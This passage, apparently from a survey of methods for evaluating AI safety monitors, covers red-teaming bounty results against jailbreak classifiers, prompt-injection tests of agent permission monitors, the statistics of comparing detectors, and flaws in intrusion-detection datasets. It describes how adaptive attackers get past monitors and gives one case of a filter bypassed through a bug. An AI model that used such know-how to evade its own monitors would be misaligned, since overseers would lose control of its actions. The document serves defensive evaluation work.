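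Outsiders can read how Anthropic obtained each of these numbers, but they cannot recalculate any of them. The same is true of Auto-review's approval rate on OpenAI's traffic.

### Attackers who respond to the monitor

Sommer and Paxson gave less weight to attackers who study the detector. They thought few would bother, since most attackers at the time would settle for any vulnerable site. This is harder to believe about chatbots, where a great many people attack the same few products.

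The argument from adaptive attackers starts from a difference between an average and a single success. A fixed test set measures the share of old attacks that a monitor catches, but an attacker needs only one attack that gets through and can keep trying. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets past it is

P(at least one miss) = 1 − dᵏ

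Monitor A, which caught 91% of attacks in the earlier example, would have a 61% chance of missing at least one of ten attempts. Monitor B, which caught 88%, would have a 72% chance.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns something from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. But the attempts may also be so similar that a monitor that stops one will probably stop the rest, and the developer may close the account before the tenth. Adaptation can also change which monitor is better. If the attacks A misses follow an obvious pattern and the ones B misses do not, attackers may find A's weakness sooner, even though A has the higher score.

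Monitors that scored well on fixed test sets have failed against testers who could adapt. Developers therefore use red-teaming, in which they invite people to attack a system and report what works. Cunningham and colleagues gave testers eight questions about weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table shows their results for four successive systems.

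| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

In the bounty programme for the two-stage version, participants made half a million queries without finding an attack that obtained answers to all eight questions in the detail an unguarded model would give. Expert testers outside the programme did find such attacks, though it took them substantial effort, so the bounty result did not show that the system was secure against better attackers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases, and recommend regular human testing as well.

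People who attack a whole system can also find faults unrelated to the classifier's judgement. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, one participant appeared to have beaten the filters completely, but the cause was a bug that let some text through after the filter had raised a flag. Scoring the same filter on a file of labelled prompts would not have revealed this bug.

### The difficulty of repeating either test

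People who favour fixed sets can accept much of this but reply that neither kind of test lets a buyer compare two products. Anthropic cannot publish its customers' conversations, and it is unlikely to run a competitor's monitor on them. Its results also may not apply to another company, because an agent that works for Anthropic's engineers gets different requests from one that works for a hospital.

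Users' approvals are also unreliable labels for what is harmless. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Still, a test set that used their approvals as labels would have counted most of auto mode's correct flags as false alarms.

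The results of red-teaming depend on who takes part and what they can earn. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for an attack. They note that this group represented only some of the possible attackers and that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. Many of the most successful reports exploited the automatic grading of answers more than weaknesses in the filters. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers more help, which makes the rows of their table harder to compare. The numbers of successes are also small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone.

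An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by having outsiders write attacks and keep them from the developer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding traces and showed Anthropic some of those that had got past auto mode. After Anthropic improved the monitor, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate on real traffic. The results on the hidden attacks are good evidence that the improvement was more than memorisation, but those attacks also form a fixed test set, which is private.

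Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This doesn't show that auto mode is the better monitor, because it had almost nothing left to stop: with permission checks switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol without checks was 19.03%, so Auto-review prevented roughly two-thirds of the successes. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so they were not adapted to either monitor. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

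Independent testers can build their own test cases for a product they can use but not inspect. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks that auto mode allowed. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database command also deleted three tables. The user had requested exactly those commands, and their side effects caused the harm. A developer might never notice such cases in live traffic, but anyone who rebuilds the tasks can try them on any monitor.

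Other outside results are hard to reconcile with the developer's. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand account of another test, gives auto mode a miss rate of 81.0% and a false-alarm rate of 19.8% on 253 actions. These figures should be treated with caution because the tasks varied by design in how clearly the user stated the request, and a language model did much of the labelling. Some of the gap from Anthropic's 17% and 0.4% must come from the choice of cases, but nobody can tell how much without a shared test set.

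### Disagreements about the facts

Part of the dispute is about priorities, since a buyer choosing between products needs a different test from a developer defending one. But supporters and critics of fixed test sets also disagree about several matters of fact:

- **Small differences.** Supporters read a lead of a few points on a shared set as evidence of a better monitor. Critics suspect that many such leads come from chance or from the choice of cases.
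- **The quality of public data.** A comparison is only as good as its labels, and it is unclear how many of the labels are wrong or how many of the attacks are out of date.
- **New data.** It is unclear whether monitors keep their order on a new dataset, as image classifiers did.
- **Adaptation.** If attackers lower every monitor's detection rate by a similar amount, the old ranking is still useful to a buyer. If they hurt some monitors much more than others, it is not.
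- **False alarms.** A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on public prompts might give a very different rate on a company's own users.
- **Long agent runs.** Most public cases are short, and critics doubt that they predict how well a monitor will follow an agent through hundreds of actions.

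## When a difference between two monitors' scores is real

Monitor A caught 182 of 200 attacks and monitor B caught 176, and each raised 10 false alarms. If the builders of the test set collected 200 more attacks from the same sources, A might lead by 12, or B by 2. The 200 attacks are a sample, and A's lead is real, in the statistical sense, if it would hold across all the attacks those sources could supply. A significance test measures how easily chance in the sampling could have produced such a lead.

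### The attacks on which the monitors disagree

Both monitors processed the same attacks, so the attacks that both caught or both missed give no reason to prefer either monitor. Suppose the 200 attacks divide as follows.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 168 | 14 |
| A misses | 8 | 10 |

McNemar's test uses only the 22 attacks on which the monitors disagree. If A and B were equally good, each of the 22 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test adds up the chances of every split at least as uneven as 14 to 8, in either direction:

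p = 2 · [C(22,14) + C(22,15) + … + C(22,22)] / 2²² = 2 · 600,370 / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.29

where C(22,k) is the number of ways in which k of the 22 attacks can favour A. Two equally good monitors that disagreed on 22 attacks would show a gap this large about 29% of the time. Researchers usually want p to be below 0.05 before they call a difference significant, and with 22 disagreements A would have needed to win 17 to 5.

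An approximate 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.6 to 7.6 percentage points, so A could be much better or slightly worse. The test set is too small to tell which, so this result doesn't show that the monitors are equally good.

The totals alone are not enough to calculate p. If A had caught every attack B caught and six more, the split would be 6 to 0 and p would be 0.03. If the monitors had disagreed as often as the totals allow, the split would be 24 to 18 and p would be 0.44. All three splits give the same detection rates, 91% and 88%. Readers therefore can't run the test from the rates alone, but they can run it easily if the evaluator publishes each monitor's verdict on each test case.

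Confirming a small lead takes a large test set. If A's true lead is three points and the monitors disagree on 11% of attacks, as they do here, an evaluator needs roughly 960 attacks for an 80% chance of a significant result. A true lead of one point requires about 8,600 attacks, and few public collections are that large.

Comparing many systems can make chance differences look real. BELLS-O tested 19 systems on jailbreaks, which makes 171 possible pairs. If all 19 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still be expected to produce up to eight or nine "significant" differences. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, though this makes real differences harder to detect.

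### Intervals for a detection or false-alarm rate

A and B each flagged 10 of 1,000 benign prompts, a false-alarm rate of 1%. The true rate could be higher or lower, and the Wilson interval is a good way to calculate by how much:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.54% to 1.83%. A company with 100,000 benign prompts a day should therefore expect between 540 and 1,830 false alarms, provided that its prompts resemble the ones in the test.

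The textbook formula, p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 0.38% to 1.62%, which is too low at both ends. When a monitor raises no false alarms, the formula gives an interval with no width, which makes the monitor appear perfect. The Wilson interval still gives a sensible upper limit in that case, such as BELLS-O's 1.3%.

The Wilson intervals for detection are 86.2% to 94.2% for A and 82.8% to 91.8% for B. Checking whether such intervals overlap, as people often do to compare two systems, ignores that both systems were tested on the same attacks. The intervals would be the same if A had won the disagreements 6 to 0, a result that is significant under McNemar's test.

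The intervals for false alarms also weaken the comparison. Both monitors raised 10 false alarms, but A's true false-alarm rate could be 0.7% and B's 1.5%. In that case, B's threshold would in effect be more permissive than A's, and some of B's 176 catches would be due to a higher false-alarm rate that the test set was too small to detect.

### Finished monitors and training methods

Dietterich (1998) showed in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* that comparing two finished monitors requires a different test from comparing two methods of training them. A company deciding which monitor to buy needs the first kind of test, while a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method usually produces better monitors needs the second.

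Dietterich's example of a finished product is an instrument that classifies blood cells, which the manufacturer trains once and then sells. His example of a method is a mail program that keeps relearning what its user considers junk, so the seller has to choose a learning algorithm rather than a single filter. He recommends McNemar's test for comparing two finished classifiers on a separate test set. When two methods are compared, the result depends by chance on the training cases as well as the test cases, since a method can do well on one training set and badly on the next. The result may also be affected by wrong labels and, for methods that start from random settings, by the random seed.

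Dietterich compared five tests by how often they found a difference between two equally good methods, and concluded that researchers should never use two of the popular ones. One treats the two error rates as if they came from separate samples. The other repeatedly splits the same data at random into training and test sets, records the difference between the methods each time, and applies a t-test to the differences. A t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically vary by chance, and it assumes that the differences are independent. A t-test on the ten differences from ten-fold cross-validation was less misleading, but it also found too many differences that did not exist.

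McNemar's test rarely detected a difference where none existed, but it doesn't measure how much scores vary when a method is retrained. For methods that are practical to train ten times, Dietterich proposed a test that does measure this variation, based on five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation. Later simulations in Nadeau and Bengio's *Inference for the Generalization Error* suggest that this test often misses real differences.

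### Why the folds of a cross-validation are not independent

In ten-fold cross-validation, each model trains on nine-tenths of the data, so any two training sets share 89% of their cases. Each test fold is also part of the training data for the other nine models. If the data include a few unusual attacks, those attacks affect nearly all of the models, so the ten scores are less informative than ten scores from fresh data.

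Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the uncertainty. For n cases in folds of m cases each, the variance of the cross-validation score is

Var = (1/n) · σ² + ((m − 1)/n) · ω + ((n − m)/n) · γ

where σ² is the variance of the error on a single case, ω is the covariance between errors in the same fold, which come from the same model, and γ is the covariance between errors in different folds. The usual estimate of uncertainty takes account of σ² and treats the errors as independent, as if ω and γ were zero.

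One might hope to estimate ω and γ from the errors themselves, but a single cross-validation does not supply enough information. Bengio and Grandvalet first show that an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average, would have to be built from products of pairs of errors. The expected value of any such estimate has the form

a · (σ² + μ²) + b · (ω + μ²) + c · (γ + μ²)

where μ is the true average error and a, b and c are numbers that the statistician may choose. To match the variance whatever the data, a must be 1/n, b must be (m − 1)/n and c must be (n − m)/n. These add up to 1. But μ² does not appear in the variance, so a, b and c must also add up to 0. No choice satisfies both conditions, so no formula can give an unbiased estimate for every kind of data.

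Shuffling the data and repeating the cross-validation doesn't solve the problem, because the new folds reuse the same cases. The error can also be large. In an experiment with linear regression on data with outliers, Bengio and Grandvalet found that the covariance between folds contributed about as much to the variance as the errors on single cases did, even with up to 20 examples per parameter. Without outliers, the covariance mattered mainly in small samples.

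### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

Because an exact answer is impossible, researchers often use an approximate correction. The usual t-test on J train-and-test splits takes the variance of the average difference to be s²/J, where s² is the variance of the J differences. Nadeau and Bengio replace it with

(1/J + n₂/n₁) · s²

where n₁ is the number of training cases in each split and n₂ the number of test cases. For ten folds, n₂/n₁ is 1/9, so 1/10 becomes 1/10 + 1/9 and the standard error grows by a factor of √2.11, or about 1.45. The added term does not shrink as J increases, so an evaluator can't make a difference significant just by splitting the same data more times.

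Suppose one training method's attack detection rate is on average 2.4 points higher than another's over ten folds, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. The usual standard error is 3/√10 = 0.95, which gives t = 2.53. That exceeds the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level. With the correction, the standard error is 1.38 and t is 1.74, so the difference is no longer significant.

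Nadeau and Bengio tried the correction on small samples from a set of 20,000 images of letters. At the 10% significance level, the ordinary t-test on random splits found false differences far more than 10% of the time. The corrected test's rate was usually close to 10% or a little below, and it detected real differences about as well as any reliable alternative.

However, they derived the correction for independent random splits, not for folds. To estimate the dependence between two splits' scores, they assumed that a score depends on the size of the training set but not on which cases are in it. Under this assumption, the scores of two random splits are related only through shared test cases. Folds never share a test case, so the same reasoning would make them independent and the correction zero. The actual dependence between folds comes from the training sets, whose contents the assumption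 ignores. The factor of 1.45 is therefore a useful but unproven precaution for ten-fold cross-validation.

### Later work on cross-validation intervals

Later research has shown that the usual intervals can fail badly but are sometimes correct. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a classifier with 90 training cases and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. A probe trained on a few hundred prompts is in a similar position, because the hidden states it reads may contain thousands of numbers. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole procedure inside each training set and checks its estimates against the fold left out. Its intervals were about right in many of the cases where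 the usual ones failed, but it requires much more training.

*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with enough data, the simple intervals are correct for stable methods. A method is stable, roughly, if replacing one training case hardly changes the errors the model makes. The paper's intervals describe the average error of the k models trained during cross-validation, not the error of the deployed model.

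A comparison of two stable methods may still be unstable. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, compared two versions of the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients, with slightly different penalties. The usual interval worked for each version alone but missed the true difference between them far too often. As the data grow, the two versions' predictions become almost the same, so the difference shrinks. The usual interval is known to work if the average squared effect of replacing one training case, multiplied by the number of training cases, becomes negligible relative to the variance of the difference across test cases. For these two versions, this ratio grows with the amount of data instead, so more data do not repair the interval. The proof concerns regression, not monitors, but developers often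 compare two versions of a monitor that differ in a single setting, and they should not assume that intervals that work for each version will also work for the difference.

There is no agreed replacement. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 kinds of interval on 19 prediction problems. They complain that proposals for new intervals often don't specify whether the interval is for the error of one trained model or of the method that produced it. The two errors are nearly equal for many simple models but can differ substantially for flexible models with many features. The study did not cover AUROC, which papers on monitors routinely report.

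O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, cover AUROC. They derive an exact formula that divides the variance into a part due to the sample and a part due to the random assignment of cases to splits. Unlike random splits, ordinary k-fold cross-validation nearly eliminates the assignment part for average errors, because it uses every case equally often for training and testing. Neither design can reduce the part due to the sample, which depends only on the data and the size of the training sets. They also warn that standard formulas for the uncertainty of a finished model's AUROC leave out the effect of retraining, so applying one to cross-validation scores may give too narrow an interval.

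An evaluator comparing finished monitors can avoid most of these difficulties by running both on a separate test set and applying McNemar's test. Cross-validation is more useful for developers who have too little data to set any aside, or who want to compare training methods.

### Comparison over several datasets

Papers on monitors usually report results on several public datasets. Pooling all the prompts lets the largest dataset dominate, while averaging the per-dataset differences lets one extreme result dominate. For example, PIGuard beat GPT-5.2 by 48.7 points on one of BELLS-O's two prompt-injection datasets and by 3 points on the other, so the average difference of 26 points is far from both results.

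The Wilcoxon signed-rank test limits the influence of extreme results by using their ranks.

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, so that the smallest gets rank 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets on which A won, and separately those on which B won.
4. Calculate how often two equally good monitors would produce sums at least as uneven as these, if each difference were equally likely to favour either.

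With five datasets there are 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of wins and losses. Even if A wins on all five, the two-sided p is 2/32 = 0.0625, because the test also counts the equally likely pattern in which B wins on all five. This test therefore cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level with five datasets, however large A's lead is. With six datasets, six wins give p = 0.031, but a single loss, even by the smallest margin, raises p to 0.0625. With eight, A can lose on the two datasets with the smallest differences and still have p = 0.039.

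The test treats each dataset as one observation, which is appropriate if the evaluator wants to know how A and B would compare on other, similar datasets. But as Dietterich pointed out, it ignores how uncertain each score is. A one-point lead on 125 prompts counts as much as the same lead on 10,000. The public datasets are also not a random sample, and some borrow prompts from each other, so six wins may represent fewer than six independent results.

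### Near-duplicates in different folds

Many attack collections contain slightly different versions of the same prompt, because people copy a jailbreak that works and change a few words. If the data contains two versions of a jailbreak and one is in the test fold of a five-fold cross-validation, the other has an 80% chance of being in the training set. With ten versions, at least one of the others is almost certain to be there. A monitor can then catch the test prompt by memorizing a near-copy from the training set.

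Near-duplicate prompts split between training and test data can create a false difference between two methods as well as inflate a score. Suppose 40% of the attacks have one near-duplicate, and methods A and B would both catch 80% of attacks that were new to them. A memorises prompts closely and catches any attack whose near-duplicate it has seen, while B does not. In five-fold cross-validation, A will then catch 86.4% of attacks and B 80%. McNemar's test does not protect against this, because A does catch more attacks on these data, and with enough prompts the difference will be highly significant.

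Grouped folds are the standard remedy. The evaluator groups near-duplicate prompts and assigns each group to a single fold, so that no test prompt has a near-duplicate in the training set. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate Gate, their company's detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets. They cut each prompt into overlapping five-character pieces and group two prompts if at least about 80% of the distinct pieces found in either one occur in both. They then run five-fold cross-validation with ordinary folds and again with grouped folds, and use the difference between the F1 scores as a measure of leakage.

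The grouped folds serve only as a check. The headline F1 of 97.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, comes from the ordinary folds, and Goehausen and Sousa do not state in the text how much the grouped result differed. Reporting the grouped result as the headline would be safer. The method also cannot link a prompt to its translation or to a thorough paraphrase, as they acknowledge, so even grouped folds may leave some leakage.

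Near-duplicates also make intervals too narrow, including on a separate test set that no one trained on. If the 14 attacks that only A caught include ten versions of one jailbreak, A's advantage rests on about five separate prompts. When attacks come in groups of m and the results within a group have correlation ρ, a sample of n attacks is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. For 200 attacks in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, that is only 36. BELLS-O's BET collection, built from just 11 requests, could have an effective size far below its 9,069 prompts.

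An evaluator can allow for this with a bootstrap that draws whole groups of cases. A bootstrap creates thousands of test sets by drawing cases at random from the real one, with repeats, and calculates the score on each. The middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. Goehausen and Sousa draw 10,000 such sets, but they draw individual prompts, so ten versions of a jailbreak count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Drawing whole groups would give wider and more accurate intervals wherever there are many near-duplicates. Duplicate records cause a similar problem in KDD Cup 99, a widely used dataset of network intrusions.

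Goehausen and Sousa also compare Gate with rivals, using the rivals' published scores rather than rerunning them. They therefore can't use McNemar's test, which requires knowing which prompts each rival missed. Instead, they call a difference noise if the rival's score lies inside Gate's interval. This is better than ranking by score alone, but it treats the rival's score as exact. On llmail, a collection of 1,000 attacks, Gate ranks first with a detection rate of 96.9%, ahead of a rival with 95.7%. Gate's Wilson interval runs from 95.6% to 97.8%, so the rival's score falls just inside it, even before allowing for the uncertainty in that score.

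### Repeated use of one test set

A developer who tries many versions of a monitor on the same test set and keeps the best one will usually overestimate its detection rate. Suppose 20 versions all have a true detection rate of 88%, and the developer tests each on the 200 attacks. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 92% on average, by luck alone. Real versions of one monitor make many of the same errors, so the effect is normally smaller, but it could easily account for A's three-point lead.

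The choice of threshold has the same effect. Goehausen and Sousa compare Gate with its rivals at equal false-alarm rates, choosing a new threshold for each comparison on the same prompts they then use for scoring. On BIPIA, a set of 125 prompts, this raises Gate's F1 from 80.2% to 91.9%. They acknowledge that such figures are slightly too high, and they rank Gate on each dataset using a single common threshold instead.

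Public leaderboards make it easier to reuse a test set, because contestants can submit repeatedly and adjust to the scores. A contestant could exploit this without reading the prompts by submitting 1,000 lists of random guesses for a test set of 1,000 cases, keeping the roughly 500 lists that score above 50%, and combining them by majority vote. The combined list would score about 71% on that test set, but still only 50% on new cases.

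Organisers often respond by limiting the number of submissions or rounding the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) criticises these rules as poorly understood and proposes an alternative with a mathematical guarantee. The organiser keeps the labels secret and publishes a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score, so a contestant learns almost nothing from small changes. Blum and Hardt report that the method withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

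Contestants can weaken the protection by opening more accounts, since each account receives its own feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases sufficient to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Doubling the accounts doubles that number, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by eight. These are worst-case guarantees, and ordinary contestants do much less damage, as Roelofs and colleagues found on Kaggle.

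The Ladder cannot protect most of the test sets used for monitors, because their labels are public and anyone can calculate a score in private. The deepset collection has only 662 prompts, and Goehausen and Sousa list published results on it for 27 other systems. Nobody knows how many unpublished versions of those systems the developers tried. An organiser who wants this protection has to keep at least some of the labels secret.

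### Samples from the same source

All of these tests and intervals treat the cases as random draws from some source, and their results apply to further draws from that source. Gate's results suggest that they may be of little use to a buyer whose traffic comes from elsewhere. In the five ordinary folds, Gate's F1 ranged from 98.48% to 98.68%, and a 95% interval for the average, with the Nadeau-Bengio correction, is about 98.5% to 98.7%. On the individual datasets where Goehausen and Sousa report F1, at a stricter threshold, it ranges from 74.6% to 99.7%. The lowest score is on ilion-bench, whose prompts have an unusual role-playing structure, although Gate had trained on other prompts from that dataset.

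The narrow interval is reasonable for new prompts from the same mixture of 16 datasets. But a company whose users write prompts like those in ilion-bench could get a much worse result, and collecting more prompts from the same mixture would not reveal this. Similarly, Fomin's probe did worse on datasets it had not trained on. A million more prompts from the original datasets would have narrowed the interval around its cross-validation score without moving that score closer to its lower score on the new datasets.

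## Errors and outdated attacks in the public datasets

A significance test such as McNemar's assumes the labels are correct. It will produce a p-value even if some of the 200 attacks are actually harmless, or if they all share a quirk that real attacks lack. Researchers in network intrusion detection have had the most time to discover such problems, because they have shared public test sets since 1998. Critics have found serious faults in the most popular sets, usually after those sets had become standard.

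### The simulated air force base

In 1998 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a comparison of intrusion detectors by Lincoln Laboratory at MIT. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues, 1999) describes how the laboratory simulated a whole air force base to produce traffic that it could label and give away. Attacking a working base and recording the traffic was out of the question, because no commander would agree and the recordings would expose mail and passwords. Lincoln's staff also considered removing the private details from real recordings and inserting attacks afterwards, but they doubted that they could remove everything, and the recordings might already contain unnoticed attacks.

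The team measured which network services a real base used and how heavily, then built an isolated network with a router in the middle. A few computers on one side generated traffic like that of a base with hundreds of users, and others generated traffic like that of the outside internet. Scripts simulated secretaries writing memos, programmers compiling and testing code, and managers answering their mail. The team injected about 300 attacks into this traffic, ranging from network scans to break-ins that gave the attacker full control of a machine. Developers received seven weeks of labelled traffic to tune their detectors, then two weeks of unlabelled traffic, and Lincoln scored the detectors' output.

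This let researchers compare both the detection and the false alarms of rival systems on the same traffic, which they had been unable to do before. In early results, the ten research systems tested did much better than a simple search for suspicious strings of text, which raised an extremely high number of false alarms. Lincoln repeated the exercise in 1999. Even its best-known critic, John McHugh, called it the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation he knew of.

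McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, concentrated on the 1998 network data and objected most to the background traffic. Lincoln claimed that it resembled traffic on real bases, but published few statistics to support the claim and no evidence that a detector would raise similar false alarms on both. Real networks carry a lot of harmless junk, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included any. The volume of traffic was also suspiciously low. It averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four days he checked, while a single building at Portland State University with about 100 workstations averaged about 500.

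The choice of attacks was also unrealistic. The data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, 99 attempts to overload a service, 64 probes and 34 break-ins from outside. On real networks, probes were by far the most common, so a detection rate calculated over all the attacks depended on the mix Lincoln had chosen. Most of the attacks in the test also hit the same three computers. A developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring nearly every other machine on the base, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

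His objections to the scoring were more technical. Lincoln counted sessions, meaning single connections from start to finish, but some detectors judge individual packets and others judge several sessions together. A false-alarm rate is only meaningful if its denominator is the number of decisions the detector made. Lincoln later reported false alarms per day, which made the result depend on how busy the network was. Spreading the same traffic over twice as many days would halve the number with the same detector. Lincoln also asked developers to give each session a degree of suspicion so it could draw a full ROC curve. This makes little sense for a detector that looks for an exact string, which is either present or absent.

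McHugh argued that people who test on artificial data must show that the artificiality did not affect the result, and that Lincoln had not done this. He did not show that Lincoln had ranked any detector wrongly. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan provided more direct evidence in 2003, when they built a trivial detector and ran it on the DARPA data. Every internet packet carries a time-to-live value, a counter that each router reduces by one. *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful* (Brugger, 2007) reports that all the malicious packets had a value of 126 or 253, and almost all the benign ones had 127 or 254. A detector could therefore find the attacks from this value alone, even though it had nothing to do with the attacks themselves.

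### KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD

Many machine-learning researchers knew the DARPA data only in a simplified form. For the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, a team converted the 1998 recordings into a table with one row per connection and 41 features, such as the number of bytes the destination sent back. The table was far easier to use than raw packets and became a standard benchmark. *KDD 1999 generation faults* (Al Tobi and Duncan, 2018) shows that the conversion introduced new faults. It removed each connection's start time and both machines' addresses and ports, which made it nearly impossible to trace a row back to the packets. It also treated every packet of ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, as a separate connection. This may be one reason two flooding attacks, smurf and neptune, make up over 71% of the rows.

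In 2007, Terry Brugger, a security researcher, asked people to stop using the KDD Cup 99 dataset. He wanted the websites that hosted it to post a warning and reviewers to mark down or reject papers that relied on it alone. Many security reviewers already did so, but data-mining researchers still used the dataset widely. After running Snort, a popular intrusion detector, on the underlying DARPA traffic, Brugger concluded that the traffic could still be used to measure detection but that any false-alarm results were meaningless.

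In 2009 Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues argued that one of the main defects of the KDD Cup 99 dataset was its large number of redundant records. If one record appears thousands of times, a detector that recognises it gets credit thousands of times, and rare attacks hardly affect the score. To address this, the team removed the duplicates and released the smaller dataset as NSL-KDD.

Removing copies stopped a few repeated records from dominating the score, but NSL-KDD still describes simulated traffic from 1998 and the attacks of that time. Al Tobi and Duncan also doubt that all the deleted rows were duplicates, because two connections between different machines on different days could look identical once the conversion had removed the times and addresses. They compared the table with the original recordings and confirmed that it contains real duplicates, but nobody can identify them from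 the 41 features alone. The missing information also makes some normal connections look identical to attacks, which deleting rows cannot fix. Earlier researchers had found 8,054 normal connections with the same features as an attack called snmpgetattack, so no detector that reads only those features could tell them apart.

KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD are still in use. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) includes both among five datasets it offers for future research. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) lists NSL-KDD among the three most common datasets in the papers it reviews, although researchers can choose from more than 80. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reviews 89 public datasets and concludes that many of the newer ones remain largely unknown, which may be one reason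 researchers still use the older ones.

Unfamiliarity is probably not the only reason old datasets are still used. Someone with a new detector wants to compare it with earlier ones, whose published scores are on the old data. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that a fair comparison requires a dataset that stays the same, but that such a dataset becomes less realistic as networks and attacks change.

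### Corrections to CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity released CICIDS2017 to address faults in older datasets. The institute recorded five days of traffic on a test network, using attacks from a 2016 list of the most common ones. A program called CICFlowMeter then summarised the packets as 2.8 million flows, each meant to represent one connection. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) examined the original packets and the program's source code, which few users of the dataset had done.

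They found that CICFlowMeter handled the end of connections incorrectly. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, each side sends a FIN packet when it has finished sending data, and the connection closes once both have done so. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN and put the remaining packets in a new flow, which got the same label. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset. They contained no attack, but a classifier could still learn to recognise them because they differed between attack programs.

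The labels were also flawed, because the dataset's builders had labelled every flow between an attacker's machine and a victim during a certain period as an attack, whatever it contained. Many of these flows carried no data from the attacker. For example, the computer controlling the infected machines refused two out of three of their connection attempts. Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows as "attempted" attacks, but they could not repair DoS Hulk, one of the largest classes. That attack is supposed to exhaust a web server by keeping connections open, but the program used to launch it sent the server a request to close each one.

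The team then trained one random forest classifier on the original data and another on the corrected data. The table gives some of the results.

| Attack class | Flows before | Flows after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Guessing passwords on a website | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
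| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Overall accuracy was 0.99 both times because benign flows and a few huge attack classes dominate the total, so that figure alone gave no sign of the errors. We can conclude little from the smallest classes, since the test for SQL injection used only three flows.

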